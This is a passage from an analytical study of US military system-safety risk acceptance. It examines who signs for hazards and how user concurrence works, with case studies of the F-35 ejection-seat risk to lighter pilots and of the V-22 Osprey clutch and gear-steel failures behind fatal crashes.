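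Users also know things that engineers would otherwise have to guess. In the supply vehicle's record, the weakest figure was the chance that someone would be standing in its path. A command that runs supply convoys could judge that figure better than a design office. Similarly, the 2000 edition justified close consultation by the program's need to take proper account of users' requirements and operating environment.

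A time limit makes the veto more useful. Forbes recommended that each acceptance last only for the event, for the time needed to install a fix, or for the rest of the system's life if no further fix is planned. Under the first two options, the program has to return to the users when the period ends. They can then ask why the promised fix is late and refuse to agree again. If the acceptance covers the rest of the system's life, they get that chance only if the risk increases.

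The protection is less direct than the argument suggests, because the people at risk don't make the decision themselves. The representative must be a peer of the accepting official, which for a High risk usually means a general, an admiral or a senior civilian. The representative may care a great deal about the crews but is also responsible for having enough aircraft to carry out missions. A mechanic who considers a risk intolerable has to persuade a chain of command that wants to keep the aircraft flying.

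The veto is probably strongest during development, when refusing a risk means waiting longer for new equipment. It is probably weakest after engineers discover a new hazard in a fleet that is already flying, because refusing the risk then can mean immediately losing a capability.

The veto does not cover 11 of the 20 risk assessment codes, including 1E. People outside the military have even less influence. Risk assessments under the standard include harm to the public, such as a death on the ground from a falling aircraft, but residents under a flight path have no representative of their own. For a test, the command responsible for the people and environment exposed to the risk is supposed to represent these residents.

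### Signing for safety while answering for cost and schedule

The officials who accept risks are also responsible for delivering the equipment. The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Defense Acquisition System* (2015) expected program managers, under the supervision of program executive officers and component acquisition executives, to "execute approved program plans". Refusing a risk can delay a test, force an expensive redesign or postpone a delivery, which immediately affects the program's budget and schedule. The harm from accepting a risk may never occur, or may occur years later under another manager.

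Senior officials can have this conflict too. The 2015 instruction allowed the department to let the component acquisition executive decide whether a program enters production. It described the commitment to production as "very expensive and difficult to reverse". The same person could therefore approve production and accept the High risk that might have delayed it.

The department had recognized part of the problem by 1993. MIL-STD-882C included a page of advice on the "conflicting incentives" of contractors, who can earn money by correcting hazards that they allowed into their own designs. It called these paid design changes "major profit centers" and warned program managers that late fixes could "wreak havoc with your budgets and schedules". Managers therefore had good reason to look for hazards early. For the same reason, a manager who found one late might prefer to accept it, though the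 page did not discuss that temptation.

Still, leaving the decision with these officials has practical advantages. They control the money and the design, so they can order a fix as well as refuse a risk. An independent safety office could block a test but couldn't pay for a better part. It might also give too little weight to the harm from delay, which can include deaths among troops who have to keep using older equipment. The 1993 advice also favored leaving the decision to managers, since programs had to justify higher risks to "the decision makers, not the Safety community".

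Sending a risk to a more senior official for acceptance somewhat shields the decision from the pressure on a single program. A program executive officer with several programs can absorb a delay to one of them more easily than that program's manager can. But a risk goes to a more senior official only if the program manager's engineers rate it high enough. The lead systems engineer, who now documents that the right official has signed, also works for the program manager.

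User concurrence involves someone who isn't responsible for the program's budget. That helps when the program wants to save money and the users would prefer a safer machine. It helps less when both want the equipment quickly, the program manager to meet a schedule and the commander to fly missions, because each then has a reason to accept the risk.

The 2020 instruction provides another partial check through independent technical review teams. These teams look for critical issues that endanger the goals of the program or mission, so they may identify a neglected hazard, but the instruction does not require them to approve each risk acceptance. Their members must be free of influence from the program office. However, the component acquisition executive approves the members, and the teams report directly to that executive, so they are not independent of the acquisition chain.

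The Army's older regulation made the deputy chief of staff for personnel, who was outside the acquisition chain, responsible for the Army Staff's position on recommendations to accept residual hazards. Acquisition officials still made the decision, but they received an opinion from an office with no program to deliver. A similar opinion on Medium risks with Catastrophic severity would address the largest remaining weakness, which is that the department's current rule requires no signature from outside the program office for these risks.

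### The reorganization of 2025 and 2026

The department's November 2025 plan to turn program executive offices into offices of portfolio acquisition executives affects who accepts Serious risks. The 2020 instruction had not been amended as of that month. A service could treat the portfolio acquisition executive as the successor without waiting for an amendment, because the rule specifies a level and not a particular post. It is unclear whether any later directive has formally made that substitution. Other officials accept High, Medium and Low risks, so the change of title would not by itself reassign them.

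The new offices could still change how the rule works. If the services merge offices with related products, one executive will accept Serious risks for more programs and may know less about each. That executive may also find it easier to delay one program for safety, because the portfolio contains others. If the new posts are more senior than the old ones, the user representative, who must be the executive's peer, will also have to be more senior.

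A more immediate problem is that the standard still identifies the users' representative through a requirements process that the department has replaced. Programs that already have a designated command can presumably keep it, but a new program needs another way to establish who may refuse a Serious or High risk. This is less of a problem for Air Force aircraft already in service, because the Air Force's 2015 policy gives the representative's role for High risks directly to the lead command's commander.

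## The F-35 ejection seat: a known risk to lighter pilots, accepted

The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps each have a version of the F-35, a single-seat fighter. Pilots began training in it years before its developers finished testing it, so officials repeatedly had to decide whether flying could continue despite a known hazard. In 2015, tests showed that the ejection seat could cause fatal neck injuries in light pilots. The services barred the lightest pilots from the aircraft, accepted the risk to a somewhat heavier group and kept flying.

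The main independent account comes from the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who oversees weapons testing. *F-35 JSF*, a chapter of the director's annual report for fiscal 2015, also describes an earlier risk acceptance. In 2011 the program and the services chose to start training with seats that had not completed their qualification tests. The aircraft also lacked a device that can save an unconscious pilot by releasing the parachute when the pilot lands in water. The program office accepted this Serious risk in June 2012 and expected the device to be fully qualified by the end of that year. According to the director, aircraft with the device began to arrive only in 2015.

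Lt. Gen. Christopher Bogdan, who ran the F-35 program, gave Congress a different account. In written answers published with the record of an October 2015 hearing, he put the first deliveries in 2014 and the risk at Medium (House Armed Services Committee, 2016). The program had expected to need the risk acceptance for about six months, but by either account it lasted much longer.

### How an ejection loads the neck

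All versions of the F-35 use the same ejection seat, made by the British company Martin-Baker. It is supposed to protect pilots who weigh between 103 and 245 pounds. Older seats had a narrower range. An undated U.S. Air Force form lists design limits of 140 to 211 pounds for the F-15, F-16 and F-22.

Light pilots are harder to protect because they tend to have weaker necks, and a heavy helmet adds to the load. The F-35's newest helmet, the Gen III, displays flight data and night-vision images inside the visor. It weighs 5.1 pounds, about 6 ounces more than the Gen II before it. Bogdan told the committee about three moments when the neck of a pilot under 136 pounds could exceed its safe load:

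- As the seat shoots up its rails, the acceleration pushes the head down. The load is slightly too high if the helmet weighs more than 4.8 pounds.
- As the seat leaves the cockpit, the wind forces the head backward. The same helmet limit applies.
- When the parachute opens, the sudden pull throws the head forward.

Airworthiness officials, who decide whether an aircraft is safe enough to fly, considered these three risks small enough to leave every pilot flying, but a fourth changed their minds. The director explained that the seat tips backward after it leaves the aircraft, so the pilot's head drops behind the shoulders with the chin up. The parachute then inflates and pulls the pilot out of the seat with great force, causing whiplash. The lighter the pilot, the more the seat tips and the further the neck bends.

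### The tests of July and August 2015

To approve the Gen III helmet for flight, the program fired ejection seats from a rocket sled at 160 knots, a typical speed for takeoff or landing. When it used a 103-pound manikin in July 2015, the neck loads exceeded the injury limits. A manikin of the same weight had done about as badly with a Gen II helmet in 2010, so the program did not blame the new helmet alone.

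In August the program repeated the test with a 136-pound manikin, which also exceeded the limits. A manikin of that weight had stayed within the limits in 2010 with the lighter helmet. The newer helmet's extra ounces may have caused the failure at 136 pounds, but there were too few tests to be sure. Bogdan later reported that seven of the 12 ejection tests with the Gen III helmet since October 2013 had been unsuccessful.

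The services responded by barring anyone under 136 pounds from flying any version of the F-35, whichever helmet they wore. Air Force Magazine's *F-35 Ejection Seat Issue Grounds Lighter Pilots* dated the restriction to August 27. The only pilot affected was a man for whom the program had already built a 4.7-pound helmet by hand.

The cutoff is odd because a pilot weighing exactly 136 pounds could still fly, even though the manikin that failed in August weighed the same. The program office estimated that pilots between 136 and 165 pounds had a 23 percent chance of dying in such an ejection and a 100 percent chance of their necks bending backward, which would cause at least some injury. For lighter pilots, the chance of a fatal injury was 98 percent, according to internal documents described in *F-35 Ejection Seats Could Endanger Many Pilots* (2015), an article in Roll Call, a newspaper that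 covers Congress. About 7 percent of Air Force officers were in the lighter group and 27 percent were in the heavier one, according to the documents.

Roll Call also reported that the program had assumed the 136-pound results were valid for pilots up to 165 pounds. Nobody had tested heavier manikins for this failure. Roll Call's *Official Confirms 'Serious' Risk to Wide Swath of F-35 Pilots* (2015) includes a written reply in which a senior Air Force official put all pilots between 136 and 199 pounds at Serious risk with the new helmet, partly because the program had no results for manikins between 136 and 244 pounds.

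At the hearing, Bogdan denied any increased risk above 136 pounds in the main part of the seat's operating range. In later written answers, he conceded a "slightly increased" risk up to 165 pounds and confirmed the Serious rating. He also mentioned 32 tests with manikins weighing between 136 and 244 pounds. Most of the program's ejection tests, however, predated the Gen III helmet.

### The ratings and the signatures

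The program rated the risk High for pilots under 136 pounds and Serious for those between 136 and 165. The documents Roll Call obtained included the program's system safety risk assessment, dated August 27. A safety executive from Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, and a safety official from Naval Air Systems Command signed it. They gave the officials above them a choice between accepting the Serious risk for the heavier group and restricting more pilots.

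On September 14, Bogdan signed a document saying he was willing to accept the risk, and recommended that the services and allied countries do the same. He told Congress that the services, not the program, accept risks for aircraft already in use, and that all of them had accepted this one. He named the officers responsible for airworthiness: the commander of Naval Air Systems Command for the Navy and Marine versions, and Lt. Gen. John Thompson, commander of the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, for the F-35A. He did not mention in that answer a user representative, whose concurrence the department required for any Serious risk.

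Bogdan described himself as both program executive officer and program director, so the F-35 lacked the usual step of referring risks up from the director to the executive officer. The main check from outside the program office was therefore the services' acceptance of the risk, though the services also wanted the aircraft.

The pilots learned of the risk but had no formal say in accepting it. Maj. Gen. Jeffrey Harrigian, who headed the Air Force's F-35 integration office, told Congress that wing commanders had informed the pilots. The Air Force also put the results of its risk assessments in a notice that each pilot had to acknowledge before flying.

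### Three ways to count the same deaths

The 23 percent figure applies only once a low-speed ejection has begun, which is rare. In an October 2015 public statement, *Air Force sets weight restrictions for F-35 pilots*, U.S. Air Force officials estimated one such ejection per 100,000 flight hours. Multiplying the two gives a probability of death per flight hour of 0.23 × 0.00001 = 0.0000023, or about one death in 435,000 hours.

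The table compares three measures at Catastrophic severity, using the example probability bands in the standard's appendix. The last row uses the planned service life of 8,000 flight hours from DOT&E's fiscal 2017 chapter, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, and assumes that pilots from one weight group fly all those hours.

| Probability of death | Under 136 pounds | 136 to 165 pounds | Code and risk level for both groups |
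|---|---|---|---|
| In one low-speed ejection | 0.98 | 0.23 | 1A, High |
| In one flight hour | 0.0000098 | 0.0000023 | 1D, Serious |
| In the life of one aircraft | 0.078 | 0.018 | 1B, High |

The choice of measure can therefore determine which official can accept the risk. The appendix's probability bands apply to the life of one item. On that basis, the risk to the heavier group would be High and would go to the component acquisition executive. It would still be High if those pilots flew only 27 percent of the hours, because the probability would be about 0.005, or Occasional. Measured per flight hour, the risk is Serious and goes to an official one level lower.

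None of the three measures reproduces the program's ratings, which put the two groups at different levels. The program must have used its own bands, a different estimate of how often pilots eject, or both.

The director wrote that the program office had labeled the risk Serious "based on the probability of death being 23 percent". That can't be the whole explanation, because a 23 percent probability would be Frequent on the example bands, which would make the risk High. Harrigian gave Congress a more plausible explanation, that the Air Force had combined the consequence with its probability and found the result acceptable for the heavier group.

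Rep. Jackie Speier of California and Bogdan used the two different measures at the hearing. Speier asked him whether he had accepted a 1-in-4 risk of death. He called that incorrect and complained that the reporter who had obtained the documents "did not know how to read the report". By his figures, a pilot under 136 pounds who "steps to the airplane" had a 1-in-50,000 chance of a neck injury from ejection, and a pilot between 136 and 165 pounds had a 1-in-200,000 chance.

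Both sides had the arithmetic roughly right. Roll Call had presented the 23 percent as the probability of a fatal injury during an ejection, and the director later published the same figure. Bogdan seems to have given the probability per flight. If a flight lasts about two hours, the Air Force's ejection rate and the two death rates give about 1 in 51,000 and 1 in 217,000, close to his numbers. His figures would then cover only fatal injuries, not all neck injuries, because the program expected every low-speed ejection of a pilot in the heavier group to cause some injury.

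Officials need both measures. The 23 percent figure matters to a pilot who has to eject just after takeoff and to an engineer who must decide whether the seat works. A commander deciding whether to keep flying for another year also needs to know how rarely anyone will use the seat. The expected number of deaths also depends on how many hours pilots fly before a fix. If pilots in the heavier group fly 27 percent of the hours, the Air Force's rate implies about 0.12 deaths among them in 200,000 flight hours, and about 12 over the full lives of the 2,457 aircraft that the Pentagon planned to buy.

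### The case for flying on, and the three fixes

The Air Force defended accepting the risk mainly by arguing that such ejections were rare. It also pointed out that no ejection seat is free of risk and that it had accepted "risk of similar magnitude" with earlier seats. Pilots lighter than 140 pounds could already fly older fighters outside the seats' design limits, with a warning that they faced a higher risk of injury.

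The F-35 seat compares less favorably with older seats when only pilots who eject are considered. The Air Force conceded that the risk of a critical injury in a low-speed ejection was higher in the F-35 than in older fighters. The Pentagon's inspector general had examined 189 Air Force ejections at 450 knots or less over two decades, according to Roll Call's *Safety Experts* (2017). The pilot died or suffered a major injury in 24 of them, but the shock of ejection caused only one death. The gap between these results and the 23 percent figure is large, although the two are not directly comparable because the 189 ejections involved pilots of all weights.

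The best argument for continuing was probably that the acceptance would be temporary. Bogdan told the committee that three fixes should be in place within 12 to 18 months:

- A lighter helmet would weigh less than 4.8 pounds, which would reduce the loads from the catapult and the wind. The designers planned to use lighter straps and cushioning and remove one of the two visors.
- A switch on the seat would delay the main parachute by a fraction of a second for light pilots, so that the seat could slow down before the parachute opened.
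- A head support panel, a piece of fabric between the parachute straps behind the pilot's head, would stop the head from snapping backward.

The switch introduced a new hazard because it could be set wrong. A light pilot with the switch on "heavy" would get the harder parachute opening, while a heavy pilot with it on "light" could hit the ground too fast after ejecting at low altitude. Engineers could have built a sensor to weigh the pilot, or left the setting to mechanics. Bogdan said the users wanted pilots to set it themselves. This gave the people at risk direct control, but it made an engineered safety feature depend on a procedure, the kind of protection the standard ranks last.

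The lighter helmet is less convenient for pilots who need both the dark and the clear visor on one flight, because they have to carry the spare visor in a cockpit with no designated place for it.

In February 2016, after limited testing, Bogdan told reporters that the fixes had "already worked". Roll Call reported that Michael Gilmore, then the test director, called the claim unfounded. The Air Force and Navy lifted the weight restriction in May 2017. Brig. Gen. Scott Pleus, who had taken over the integration office, said in a U.S. Air Force announcement that he had briefed every F-35 pilot in the service and that the modified seat was the safest he had ever flown.

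After the restriction was lifted, most jets still had the old seat. By September 2017 the program had modified only four of the 235 then flying. DOT&E expected new aircraft to have the new seat from January 2018, and training to open to pilots under 136 pounds in December 2017 at the earliest. Most pilots between 136 and 165 pounds were therefore still flying with the seat whose risk had been accepted in 2015.

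### A second Serious risk in 2017

The tests of the modified seat had mostly simulated stable flight. They didn't show what would happen if an aircraft were spinning, falling or sliding sideways, which engineers call off-nominal conditions. Bogdan had told Congress in 2015 that the F-35's specification didn't require sled tests for these cases.

The program office and the Air Force's airworthiness experts rated this gap very differently. The program office rated the overall risk of injury Low, based on computer simulations and limited ground tests of the head support panel. The airworthiness experts rated it Serious in off-nominal ejections below 190 knots for pilots weighing 103 to 135 pounds with the lighter helmet, and for those weighing 136 to 150 pounds with any helmet. They thought a light pilot's head might miss the panel altogether, causing death or total disability. They did not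 recommend keeping anyone from flying, and DOT&E reported that the tests in stable conditions had reduced the risk enough to lift the restriction.

The Low rating seems inconsistent with the standard's matrix, which assigns that level only to hazards of Negligible severity. The program office must have used a different matrix or rated the injury as much less severe than the airworthiness experts did. A Low risk would have needed only the program manager's signature.

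Because the experts rated the risk Serious, the decision to accept it went to Thompson. On May 1, about two weeks before Air Force officials assured reporters that the seat was fixed, he signed a statement that he had "reviewed and accepted the Serious Level risk". According to the document, 22 pilots were expected to suffer injuries, from minor to fatal, over the life of the fleet. The experts recommended further tests that would take nine to 12 months and cost at least $1 million. The program office declined to run them. Its spokesman told Roll Call that the tests were not cost-effective and that the risk came from a "lack of validated analyses", not from an unsafe seat.

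The spokesman had a point, since the seat had not failed in these conditions and the experts had raised the rating because data were missing. But the program had lowered its own rating based on simulations that no full test had confirmed. Bogdan had said one ejection test cost about $500,000. Even if the tests had prevented only one death, $1 million would have been a modest price for a program of over $400 billion.

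The prediction of 22 injuries is doubtful. Roll Call quoted one estimate that about 2 percent of ejections are off-nominal. At that rate, even if every off-nominal ejection injured the pilot, it would take about 1,100 ejections to produce 22 injuries. The Air Force's earlier estimate implied only about 200 low-speed ejections over the lives of all the planned US aircraft. Either off-nominal ejections are more common than 2 percent, or the experts' forecast was too high.

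DOT&E agreed with the experts that more tests were needed. It was also concerned that fragments of the canopy, which shatters before the seat leaves the aircraft, could hit the pilot, especially if the aircraft was out of control. The program had run one off-nominal sled test of the canopy in 2012, but the helmet had changed a good deal since then.

### What outsiders could check

Few people outside the F-35 program could examine its written reasons for accepting the risk. In the fiscal 2015 report, the director wrote that the basis for doing so for pilots between 136 and 165 pounds was "unknown". By then the Air Force had publicly cited the rarity of ejections and the record of older seats, so the director presumably lacked the analysis behind those reasons, such as the probability bands and the assumptions about pilots above 136 pounds.

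Bogdan regarded the risk assessment as an internal document that "should have never been publicly released". He opened an investigation into how the reporter had obtained it, but also offered to show Speier the analysis. The standard requires the government to keep such documents, but this does not make them public.

Two ratings in a list of other ejection risks that Bogdan sent to Congress are hard to reconcile. The list rates fatal injuries in ejections outside the "terrain clearance envelope" (roughly the conditions in which the parachute has time to work) as Serious, with a probability of 0.7 per ten million flight hours. It rates fatal injuries in ejections above 550 knots as only Medium, although their probability is about 13 times higher, at 9 per ten million flight hours. Under the standard's matrix, a rarer mishap can't be rated higher than a more likely one of the same severity.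 One of the figures may be a misprint, or the program may have measured the two risks differently.

Review had improved by 2017, at least inside the Pentagon. The program office gave DOT&E both its own assessment and the airworthiness experts' dissent, so that year's annual report could give both ratings and the reasons for each. The public learned of Thompson's signed acceptance and the prediction of 22 injuries only through a leak. When Roll Call asked for a copy, Air Force officials told it to file a Freedom of Information Act request.

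## The Osprey's clutch: a hazard seen in 2010 and a fatal crash in 2022

The dispute over the F-35 seat was mostly about probability, since engineers already knew how the seat injured light pilots. The V-22 Osprey program, by contrast, did not understand why the aircraft's clutch slipped, though it rated the hazard as Serious. It first saw the problem in 2010. In 2022 the hazard caused a crash in California that killed five Marines, and the services did not introduce an effective measure against it until 2023.

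The Osprey takes off and lands like a helicopter and tilts its engines and rotors forward to fly like an airplane. Bell and Boeing build it together, and the Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy each fly a version. A joint program office within Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) manages all three versions.

### How a hard clutch engagement happens

Each of the Osprey's two engines drives a large rotor, called a proprotor, through a gearbox. Power enters the gearbox through the input quill assembly, which contains the clutch. A shaft connects the two sides, so one engine can drive both rotors if the other fails.

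A hard clutch engagement is a brief failure of this arrangement:

1. The clutch on one side slips, and the engine stops driving its rotor.
2. The aircraft automatically shifts the whole load to the other engine, which drives both rotors through the connecting shaft.
3. The clutch suddenly grabs again and sends a surge of power through the drive system, which makes the aircraft lurch.
4. In most cases both engines quickly go back to sharing the load, according to Janes, a defense publisher.

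Air Force Times (2023), citing the Marine Corps' investigation of the crash, reported that the surge often does severe damage. Toropin (2023), in *Marine Corps Suspected Part Causing Osprey Clutch Failures in 2010*, wrote that it can shred both the parts that power the rotors and the backup parts that keep the aircraft flying on one engine. The shared power supply in the supply vehicle was a similar weakness.

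### Twelve years of work on an unknown cause

NAVAIR published a review of the Osprey in December 2025. According to The Air Current (2025), the review traced the first hard clutch engagement to 2010 and gave the hazard's rating as 1D. That rating means a Serious risk, so accepting it required the users' concurrence.

The program also identified the right part early. According to a Marine Corps document that Toropin obtained, the input quill assembly came under suspicion after the first event. But the engineers did not know why it had failed, and they could not reproduce a hard clutch engagement in a laboratory, where instruments could have recorded the sequence that led to it.

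The program had trouble verifying any fix because it could not produce the failure on demand. If the old clutch runs on a test stand without slipping, the same result from a new clutch is weak evidence that the problem is fixed. The program started to redesign the assembly in 2017, but that effort failed in 2020, and a second one began in 2022. In between, it ran fault tests, rewrote procedures and updated the simulators pilots use to practice for emergencies.

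In 2017 an Air Force Osprey had another clutch event in flight and made an emergency landing on one engine. In August 2022, after a cluster of these events, the Air Force grounded its Ospreys. The Marine Corps, which had far more of them, announced the next day that it did not need to ground its own. Officials assured reporters that "in every incident, the aircraft landed safely".

Two months earlier, five Marines had died in a crash that investigators had not yet explained. Even without that crash, the safe landings were weak reassurance. The program had rated the hazard's severity as Catastrophic, so its engineers already believed that a future event could destroy an aircraft.

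### The crash of June 8, 2022

An Osprey with the call sign Swift 11 was practicing tail gunnery with a second aircraft at a range near Glamis, California. The crew radioed that they had "hot boxes", meaning the oil in at least one gearbox was too hot, according to Defense One (2023). They planned to switch to airplane mode and climb to cool the oil. Swift 11 then crashed, killing Capt. Nicholas Losapio, Capt. John Sax, Cpl. Nathan Carlson, Cpl. Seth Rasmuson and Lance Cpl. Evan Strickland.

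The U.S. Marine Corps published the findings in July 2023 in *Marine Corps Releases Command Investigation Into the MV-22B Osprey Mishap in California* (2023). Investigators blamed a "dual hard clutch engagement", which caused one engine and the connecting drive system to fail together. This left the right proprotor without enough thrust, and the crew could not recover control. Investigators found no error by the crew or the mechanics, and nothing the crew could have done to anticipate or prevent the crash.

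Investigators had no flight data because fire consumed the aircraft and they never recovered the recorder. The Independent reported that there were also no direct witnesses. The exact sequence of events is therefore less certain than the cause. Toropin took "dual" to mean that both of the aircraft's clutches failed at the same time, but the Marine Corps' summary does not specify which clutches slipped.

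Before the crash, the Marine Corps did not know that a double engagement was possible, and no model or simulation had indicated it. This limited what procedures could achieve, because instructors can only rehearse emergencies that someone has foreseen, and there was no useful response to teach for this one.

It is unclear how many hard clutch engagements preceded the crash. Investigators counted at least 15 since 2010, according to Janes, while the program office told Defense One that the crash was the 16th. Sixteen is probably the total by mid-2023 rather than the crash's place in the sequence. At least one event seems to have followed the crash, since an Osprey made an emergency landing in Norway in August 2022 because of a clutch problem (photograph caption in Newsday, 2025). Toropin also counted 16 events in all, two of them double.

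### The 800-hour limit

On February 3, 2023, the three services limited how long an input quill assembly could stay in an aircraft. NAVAIR's announcement, *V-22 Joint Program Issues Bulletin to Restrict Flights* (2023), cited a "progressive increase" in hard clutch engagements and continuing engineering analysis. Mechanics had to replace older assemblies before those Ospreys could fly. The program office kept the limit secret for security reasons, but the crash investigation later revealed it was 800 flight hours.

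The Marine Corps claimed that the limit made a hard clutch engagement 99 percent less likely, "based on the data", but its public summary did not identify the data. According to The Independent, Col. Brian Taylor, the program manager, gave the same figure but acknowledged that engineers had not found the root cause and that the risk remained. The widow of one of the Marines and several aviation experts told the news site Military.com that they doubted the claim.

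The 99 percent figure can hardly come from counting events, because there were only 16. Even if all 16 had involved assemblies with more than 800 hours, it would still be plausible that as many as one event in six happens in a newer assembly. The figure must therefore rest on a model, presumably of how the clutch wears with age. The model may be right, but engineers who do not know why a clutch slips cannot be sure that wear is the whole explanation.

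Experience since then has been encouraging. In February 2026, Vice Adm. John Dougherty, the commander of NAVAIR, and Brig. Gen. David Walsh, the program executive officer responsible for the Osprey, told Congress in *V-22 Program Update* (2026) that Ospreys had flown more than 127,000 hours under the limit without an incident, out of over 840,000 in the aircraft's history.

As a rough check, subtracting one total from the other leaves about 713,000 hours before the limit. The fleet had sixteen events in that time, or about one every 45,000 hours. At that average rate, it would have had about 2.8 events in the next 127,000 hours. The table shows the probability of having no events in those hours if the limit had reduced the rate by various amounts, assuming that events occur independently.

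| True reduction in the rate | Expected events in 127,000 hours | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 6% |
| 50 percent | 1.4 | 24% |
| 90 percent | 0.3 | 75% |
| 99 percent | 0.03 | 97% |

The limit has probably helped, especially since events had been growing more frequent and the average understates the rate just before 2023. But the clean record fits a 90 percent reduction nearly as well as a 99 percent reduction. To demonstrate a 99 percent reduction from flying alone, with 95 percent confidence, the fleet would need to fly about 13 million hours without an event, about 16 times as many as it has flown since the program began.

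The assemblies may also be well short of their 800-hour limit. Spread over roughly 400 aircraft, 127,000 hours comes to about 300 hours each, so assemblies that mechanics installed in 2023 have, on average, more than half their permitted life left. Presumably, relatively few of those hours came from assemblies near the limit, where any problem with it would be most likely to appear.

### A logged hazard and an open loop

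NAVAIR concluded that the program had an "incomplete understanding" of how the assembly failed. According to the review, as quoted by The Air Current, the program therefore had no effective mitigation "against the worst credible outcome until 2023".

The rating is fairly consistent with the fleet's record. The Air Current took the letter D to mean at least one such mishap per million flight hours, and the fleet had one fatal crash from this cause in about 713,000 hours before the limit. A single crash can't confirm a probability, but it gives no reason to think the engineers rated the hazard too low.

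The process failed later, at verification. A program can easily show that crews have a new procedure or an updated simulator. To confirm that the mitigation works, it needs to know what causes the clutch failure, or at least have evidence that the mitigation prevents it. The Osprey program had neither, so it could record mitigations as complete while the hazard remained as dangerous as before.

The labels that the program uses for its risk assessments don't make this problem easy to see. Moldafsky (2026), in *Osprey Aircraft*, testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explained them:

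- "Open" means that the program has identified a risk but not yet analyzed it or responded with a mitigation.
- "Monitor" means that the program is studying trends before it decides on a response.
- "Closed" means that it has completed its mitigations and accepted the risk that remains.

There is no separate label for a risk whose mitigations are complete but unproven. In principle, the program could have closed the clutch hazard after updating the simulators, if the right official had accepted the remaining risk.

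The Marine Corps' 2023 summary was similarly ambiguous. It listed "design and field a new Proprotor Gearbox Input Quill Assembly" among the actions that the service "has taken". More than two years later, the new assembly was still in testing.

Amber Sax, whose husband John died in the crash, said in response to the GAO's findings in December 2025 that it was clear "these risks were not properly assessed", according to Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025). The 1D rating is some evidence against this, but she was right about the analysis behind it, which missed the possibility of a double engagement.

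The program's best defense is that the problem was difficult. Engineers had little to study because there had been one event in tens of thousands of flight hours and they had no way to reproduce it. They may have needed a dozen or more cases to see a link with the age of the assembly. It would be unfair to assume the 800-hour limit was an obvious choice in 2010.

Still, a program can set a life limit without fully explaining the failure. The 2023 limit took effect while the cause was still unknown, and the program had suspected the right part for 13 years. It could have set a cautious replacement interval earlier and lengthened it as evidence came in, though this would have cost money and kept aircraft on the ground.

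The need for three services to agree may have been another obstacle. Aviation Week's *Gearbox Issue's Root Cause Elusive As USAF Investigates V-22 Crashes* reported that at one point Air Force Special Operations Command was considering rebuilt assemblies for all its Ospreys, while the Marine Corps and Navy had not decided whether to do the same. Defense One reported NAVAIR's view that the services' different missions, priorities and tolerance for risk made quick safety fixes harder.

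### The redesigned assembly

A fully redesigned input quill assembly was in testing in February 2026, according to Dougherty and Walsh. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Budgets For V-22 Clutch Upgrade* reported that the Navy had planned to begin replacing the troublesome clutch parts in 2026. Dougherty now expects the new assembly to reach the fleet in "late 2027", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with Every Planned V-22 Fix* (2026). The improved gearboxes that the services began installing in January 2026 address a separate hazard, impurities in the gear steel.

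Aviation Week also reported that the Navy was narrowing down the root cause. If engineers can confirm it, they can test the new assembly under the conditions that made the old one slip. Otherwise they will again have to judge a fix mainly by waiting for rare events. Given the old average rate of these events, the fleet would have to fly about 134,000 hours without one before the program could conclude, with 95% confidence, that the new design was any better than the original flown without a life limit.

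The work will take years even if the tests go well. NAVAIR plans to fit the last Ospreys with the new assembly by 2034, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025). Until an aircraft has the new assembly, its crew will depend on the 800-hour limit.

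## The Osprey's gear steel: serious risks never put up for acceptance

While the V-22 program office was still trying to understand the clutch, it also had evidence that impurities in the steel were causing gears to crack in the same gearboxes. Engineers rated the risk 1D, or Serious, in 2014 and again in 2020, so an official at program executive officer level should have decided whether to accept it, with the users' concurrence. The program office apparently didn't ask for that decision or concurrence until after November 29, 2023, when an Air Force Osprey crashed off the Japanese island of Yakushima, killing all eight people on board.

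### Inclusions in X-53 steel

Most of the Osprey's power gears are made of an alloy called X-53. Its developers wanted a steel that would let a gearbox run longer after losing its oil, and Bell chose it because it tolerates heat well. The steel can contain inclusions, which are specks of foreign material where a crack can start. Many are byproducts of the melting process that purifies the metal, and inclusions can be too small for existing inspections to find.

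A materials engineer quoted in The Air Current's *Flawed metal & failed communication* (2024) compared an inclusion to one raisin in a loaf of bread the size of a car. Any one slice is unlikely to contain the raisin, but someone who keeps making toast will eventually find it. The odds of encountering an inclusion therefore depend on how much steel an aircraft uses. By 2014, the parts made for the Osprey weighed almost ten times as much as those made for the H-1 helicopters, which use the same alloy. Bell's engineers later rated the H-1 risk 1E, one letter lower than the Osprey's.

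Bell Boeing and NAVAIR had known about the inclusions since 2011. The inclusions turned up in steel from several manufacturers, and supplier audits found no mistake to correct, so the program couldn't just withdraw a bad batch. The first in-flight gear failure that engineers attributed to an inclusion happened in 2013. Ten such component failures occurred in the decade before the Yakushima crash. Each set off a cockpit warning, and the aircraft landed safely.

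The gearbox's design made those landings look more reassuring than they were. Each gearbox slows the engine's rotation by a factor of about 38, partly through two sets of planetary gears, in which small gears called pinions circle a central sun gear. The high-speed set has five pinions and the low-speed set has six. Bell's engineers expected that if one pinion cracked, the others would carry the load. They were right about the low-speed set. Seven low-speed pinions had cracked all the way through without seriously damaging the parts around them, and ground tests showed that an Osprey could fly for more than eight hours in that condition. The engineers assumed that the high-speed set was similarly robust.

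### How the gearbox failed

The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, released in August 2024, reconstructed the failure from the wreckage. A high-speed pinion in the left gearbox cracked and broke into pieces. At least one piece wedged in the frame that holds the pinions and ground against the sun gear until it had stripped off all the gear's teeth. The gearbox could then no longer turn the left rotor.

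The shaft that lets one engine drive both rotors could not help, because its power enters the gearbox ahead of the stripped gear. The Osprey was about 800 feet up and half a mile from the runway. It rolled over twice to the left and hit the water, and the pilots could have done nothing to recover.

Investigators suspected that an inclusion had started the crack, but they could not prove it because the grinding had destroyed the evidence of how it began. They found tiny inclusions within the permitted size limits in the broken pinion, and similar ones in an intact pinion from the right gearbox. Another manufacturing defect or a piece of loose debris remained a possible cause.

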